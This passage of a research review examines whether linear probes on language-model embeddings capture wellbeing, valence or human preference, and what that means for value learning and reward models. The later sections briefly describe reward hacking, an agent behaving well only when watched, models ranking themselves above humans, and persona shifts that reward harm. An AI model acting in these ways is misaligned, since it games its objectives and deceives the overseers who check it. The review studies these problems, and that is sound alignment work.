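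However, the finer categories were hard to read. Li and colleagues' best linear probe explained only 26% of the variance across the ten categories, and 34% for care and harm. Noisy labels probably explain some of this poor fit, since each record had only one annotator. Even so, models seem to represent several kinds of good and bad without separating them cleanly.

That gives little support to the claim that the one-component probe finds wellbeing specifically. A broad property like valence is most likely to appear in the first component, while finer distinctions tend to appear in later ones. For example, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the first component of two models' representations of 171 emotions tracks human valence ratings, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Some of the 300-component probe's higher accuracy may come from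 distinctions that the first component misses, but valence is the better-supported explanation for the first component.

### Pairs that would separate wellbeing from valence

The decisive control would be a set of pairs in which wellbeing and surface valence conflict. For example, "The biopsy came back negative" is better news than "The biopsy came back positive", missing a flight that later crashed is better than catching it, and a stalker losing interest in you is better than him adoring you. A fair test would also include pairs on the same subjects in which wellbeing and valence agree. Cho and colleagues' sentences are a useful model because they vary two kinds of value independently.

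The probe should not be trained further after ETHICS. If it tracks wellbeing, its accuracy should be similar on both sets. If it tracks valence, it should do well where valence and wellbeing agree and fall far below 50% where they conflict. If valence alone explained its 73.9% accuracy, it would score about 26% on the conflicting pairs, assuming valence was as strong a cue there. The ETHICS Hard Test set is a rough, uncontrolled version of this experiment because it contains many misleading cues.

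A low score could also mean that the embedding model doesn't encode what a negative biopsy is. To check, researchers could train a 300-component probe on some of the conflicting pairs and test it on others about different subjects. If that probe scored well, the embedding would contain the information, but the first component wouldn't capture it.

To separate wellbeing from momentary pleasantness, researchers would need different pairs of scenarios and new labels. In one scenario, someone might have a painful operation that saves their sight, and in the other, they might skip it and have a pleasant afternoon. Researchers would have to ask labelers which scenario was better for the person, not which was more pleasant, and the answers might depend on the theory of wellbeing the labelers had in mind.

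A much easier check, which needs no new judgments, is to add grammatical errors to existing scenarios and see whether the probe's scores fall. "I buyed a new toothbrush" describes the same event as "I bought a new toothbrush", so a probe for wellbeing should give the two sentences nearly the same score.

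## What does the result imply for teaching AI systems human values?

Even a direction that tracks only pleasantness would be useful if it helped give an AI system its objective. Developers can't easily write an objective by hand, because people care about more things than they can list, and a system that pursues an incomplete list may sacrifice whatever is missing. Value learning is the alternative: getting the objective from evidence about what people value. The hopeful argument for doing this with language models has four steps:

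1. A model that has read enough text already represents what people like and dislike.
2. A small number of labels is enough to locate that representation.
3. The result is a function that can score any situation someone can describe in words.
4. An agent can use the scores to choose its actions, or developers can use them to block actions that score badly.

The wellbeing study supports the first two steps for pleasantness in short everyday scenarios. It didn't involve an agent, so the fourth remains untested.

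Hendrycks and colleagues proposed something similar when they introduced ETHICS. They suggested that learned representations could help an agent choose good actions and help a system work out what someone means by a vague command. They hoped that a robust model of human values might eventually protect against reward hacking, where a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. They designed ETHICS to measure ethical knowledge and thought it was too small to teach a model that knowledge, so their proposal relies on pretraining to supply most of it.

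A system that blocks bad actions needs a threshold for what counts as bad. Comparisons between scenarios only rank them, so developers would need extra labels to set that threshold.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) put the first two steps into practice. They trained a linear probe on 500 pairs of chatbot replies for which people had marked the better one. They used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs, then trained the language model on those. This worked better than training directly on the 500 human labels. When asked to label pairs from the Nectar dataset directly, the small model Qwen 3 0.6B picked the preferred reply in 49.8% of them, no better than guessing, while a probe on its activations got 75.3%. Another language model judged the final results, so some of the gains may reflect that model's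 biases.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models* and argue that any model trained to predict the next word already contains a general reward function. They prove that this function is equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. But the behaviour here is writing, so the inferred function may give more reward to what people tend to write than to what is good for them.

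### The same formula in reward models

Developers already train chatbots with something very close to the wellbeing probe. A reward model scores a reply by applying a linear function to a language model's last hidden state:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the last layer's state at the final token, and w and b are the weights and offset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the default design. Developers usually fit it to pairs of replies, using the same logistic formula as the probe.

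The main difference is that reward modeling usually retrains the whole language model along with w and b. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, did this with two Qwen models. Retraining can create features that the pretrained model lacked, so a good reward model is weak evidence about what pretraining supplied.

Reward models built on frozen embeddings are better evidence. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks and decision trees on embeddings from Gemma-2B and compared them with reward models fine-tuned from language models. The small models judged harmlessness as well as the fine-tuned ones did, but they judged helpfulness less well than a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which gained more from extra and better labels. The small models still performed well when labels were few or unreliable, and one trained in 28 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B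 took 79 minutes on a GPU. These small models are nonlinear, so a linear probe might do worse.

Retraining doesn't erase the values a model learned in pretraining, either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models, and it generally grew with model size.

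This complicates the first step of the hopeful argument. Pretraining does supply lasting information about values, but the emphasis can differ between two companies' models, and using a larger model won't necessarily correct it.

### What happens when an agent maximises the score

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the utilitarianism task and found that it gave some absurd scores. "I won $100,000" scored 15.2, "I won $101,000" 14.9, and "I won $101,101" 11.5. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The model also scored everyone on Earth dying higher than the narrator having a severe car accident. Yet it gets 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs right, more than the one-component wellbeing probe.

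Accuracy hides these errors because it is an average over pairs, while an agent that maximises the score picks only the top-ranked option. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from, and the function puts the worst plan first but ranks the other 999 correctly. The agent chooses the worst plan, even though the function is wrong about only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs and so has an accuracy of 99.8%.

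In the comments on the 2023 post, Emmons listed as an open question whether models' knowledge of wellbeing is "robust enough to be used as an optimization target".

Later evidence suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to this question. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) covers reward models that apply a linear function to a frozen model of images and text. Higher accuracy on preference pairs didn't always make them better at choosing the best of several captions. Retraining them on checked outputs from the captioning model improved their choices but lowered their benchmark accuracy.

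That retraining is a partial remedy, but it needs someone who can tell which outputs are good. Developers could also use the function only to veto actions. A veto wouldn't stop the worst plan in the example, since the function rates it highest, but an agent with some other goal would have no special reason to look for that plan. Developers could also train several reward models and average them, which takes little compute when the embeddings are frozen. Sun and colleagues trained ten at a time. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but ten models that use the same embedding will all miss whatever it leaves out.

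RoBERTa-large dates from 2019. Current models can correctly identify $101,101 as more than $100,000, but it is less clear whether a probe's scores reflect that. Freire and colleagues report their probe's accuracy on pairs of scenarios but not its scores for individual scenarios. Running it on these same sentences would take minutes.

### Is preference harder to read than pleasantness?

Reward models usually have to predict which reply people prefer, not which scenario is more pleasant. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested how well a linear probe on a frozen model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, could do this using replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs, compared with 51.8% for always choosing the longer reply and 64.9% for a small nonlinear network.

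The first version of the preprint reported 84.5% because training data had leaked into the test set. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's hidden state from the preferred reply's to get a difference, Δ, and added a mirrored copy, −Δ, with the opposite label. Kirin then split the data by row instead of by pair, so a test row could have its mirrored copy in the training set. The probe's score is w · Δ for one row and −(w · Δ) for the other, so a probe that had memorised the answer for one automatically got the other right.

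Keeping both rows on the same side of the split removed the leak, and the figure in the second version was 56.5%. This was too low because Kirin had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two replies differ. That made 615 of the 8,000 pairs identical, and the scoring counted each of them as an error. Fixing this raised the figure to 60.6%, or 61.5% with only the states from the last of Ouro's four passes through its layers.

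The wellbeing probe gets 74% to 82%, but its labels are more consistent, so its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that preference is much harder to read than pleasantness. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded sets of scenarios that people ranked differently, while annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif take that 63% as roughly the highest accuracy possible on HH-RLHF, and their own probes reach about 60%.

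The real ceiling is probably higher than 63%. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is about 75%. A perfect probe would then match about 75% of the labels. The ceiling would be as low as 63% only if people were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

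Noisy labels explain some of the low score, but probably not all of it. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes exceed 75% on Nectar, which suggests that the choice of dataset matters more than any general difference between preference and pleasantness. The wellbeing result still doesn't justify expecting 80% on the close calls that people disagree about.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

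One commenter on the 2023 post thought the study addressed the wrong problem, because a superintelligent AI would understand what people want at least as well as people do but might not care. Another was more hopeful and argued that human values may be complex and fragile, but language models are good at learning such things, so alignment had turned out to be much easier than people feared a decade earlier.

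Emmons's replies in the thread were about what models know. He said that the largest models generally did best and called understanding of ETHICS a "blessing of scale", meaning that it improves as models grow. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it doesn't answer the first commenter. ETHICS scores largely track general capability, and knowing what hurts people is as useful for harming them as for helping them.

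People were arguing about this before the post. Rob Bensinger argued the sceptical side in 2013 in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Matthew Barnett argued the hopeful side in October 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett accepted that understanding values is different from caring about them. But he argued that developers could consult GPT-4 to tell good outcomes from bad, and that some alignment researchers had expected this ability to be much harder to get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those researchers, replied that he had always expected capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting those values into its goals.

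Barnett's point helps the hopeful argument, which doesn't require the language model to care about anything. The probe is a function separate from the model, and developers would train an agent to score well on it. But the agent could learn to score well without caring about the goal behind the scores, for instance by behaving well only when it expects someone to check.

### What models themselves favour

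Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that the value-learning problem persists even though models have learned what human norms are. The team, which again included Hendrycks, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The ETHICS questions are instead about what is pleasant for a person.

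They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts the choices with

Pr(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The fit improved with model size. Circular preferences made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

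The models' preferences were consistent, but people would not always endorse them. In some cases, they ranked the models themselves above humans. Retraining one model to match a citizen assembly's preferences reduced the model's political bias, including on new scenarios. So a model's preferences can be changed, but knowing human norms had not been enough to make them acceptable.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, and a utility function can fit them without corresponding to any mechanism inside the model that produces its choices. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about a later study that used the same method.

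In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, fitted a utility for each task from these choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

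In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. From one extreme of steering to the other, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The probe's direction can therefore control Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't depend on it. Williams notes that removing it left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and that steering didn't work in Qwen.

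The most important result for value learning is that the probe's scores depended on the persona, or character, the model was playing. With Gemma as the default assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below matched benign ones on the probe. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points above the benign ones. Gilg and colleagues ran a similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, where harmful tasks scored below benign ones under both personas.

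A value direction from a chat model may therefore track what the character the model is playing favours, not what is good for people. A developer who used it as a reward could reward harm if the character changed. The wellbeing study has less of this problem, because text-embedding-ada-002 represents a passage without playing a character. But for the same reason, the study can't show what an AI system would choose.

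### Reward training reuses an existing direction

There is some evidence that training builds on the sense of good and bad that a model already has. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained language models to navigate a text maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third only a tiny penalty per step. For each outcome, the researchers averaged the models' activations on moves that led to it and subtracted the average for the other moves. The resulting reward and penalty directions were almost exactly opposite.

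Those directions also affected behaviour unrelated to mazes. Adding the penalty direction made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt correct reasoning, refuse more requests and report less confidence. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. Both directions also had these effects in copies of the models that had not been trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had used an existing direction, which they call functional welfare and describe as an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals.

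The Hugging Face user davidafrica repeated the experiment in *functional-wellbeing*. The similarity between the two directions was −0.54 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.86 in a 14-billion-parameter one, where −1 means exactly opposite. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze, so the opposition seems to appear only when the model learns the task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used another method and found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B. This direction tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed, and steering the model towards success makes it correct itself less.

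This supports the idea that later training can draw on evaluative representations from pretraining instead of building new ones. It is much weaker evidence that those representations will make a system care about people. The maze direction tracks the model's success at its own task, and Williams points out that its similarity to the main positive–negative axis of emotion concepts is only 0.12. A model rewarded for deceiving customers might well use the same direction to represent that it had successfully deceived one.
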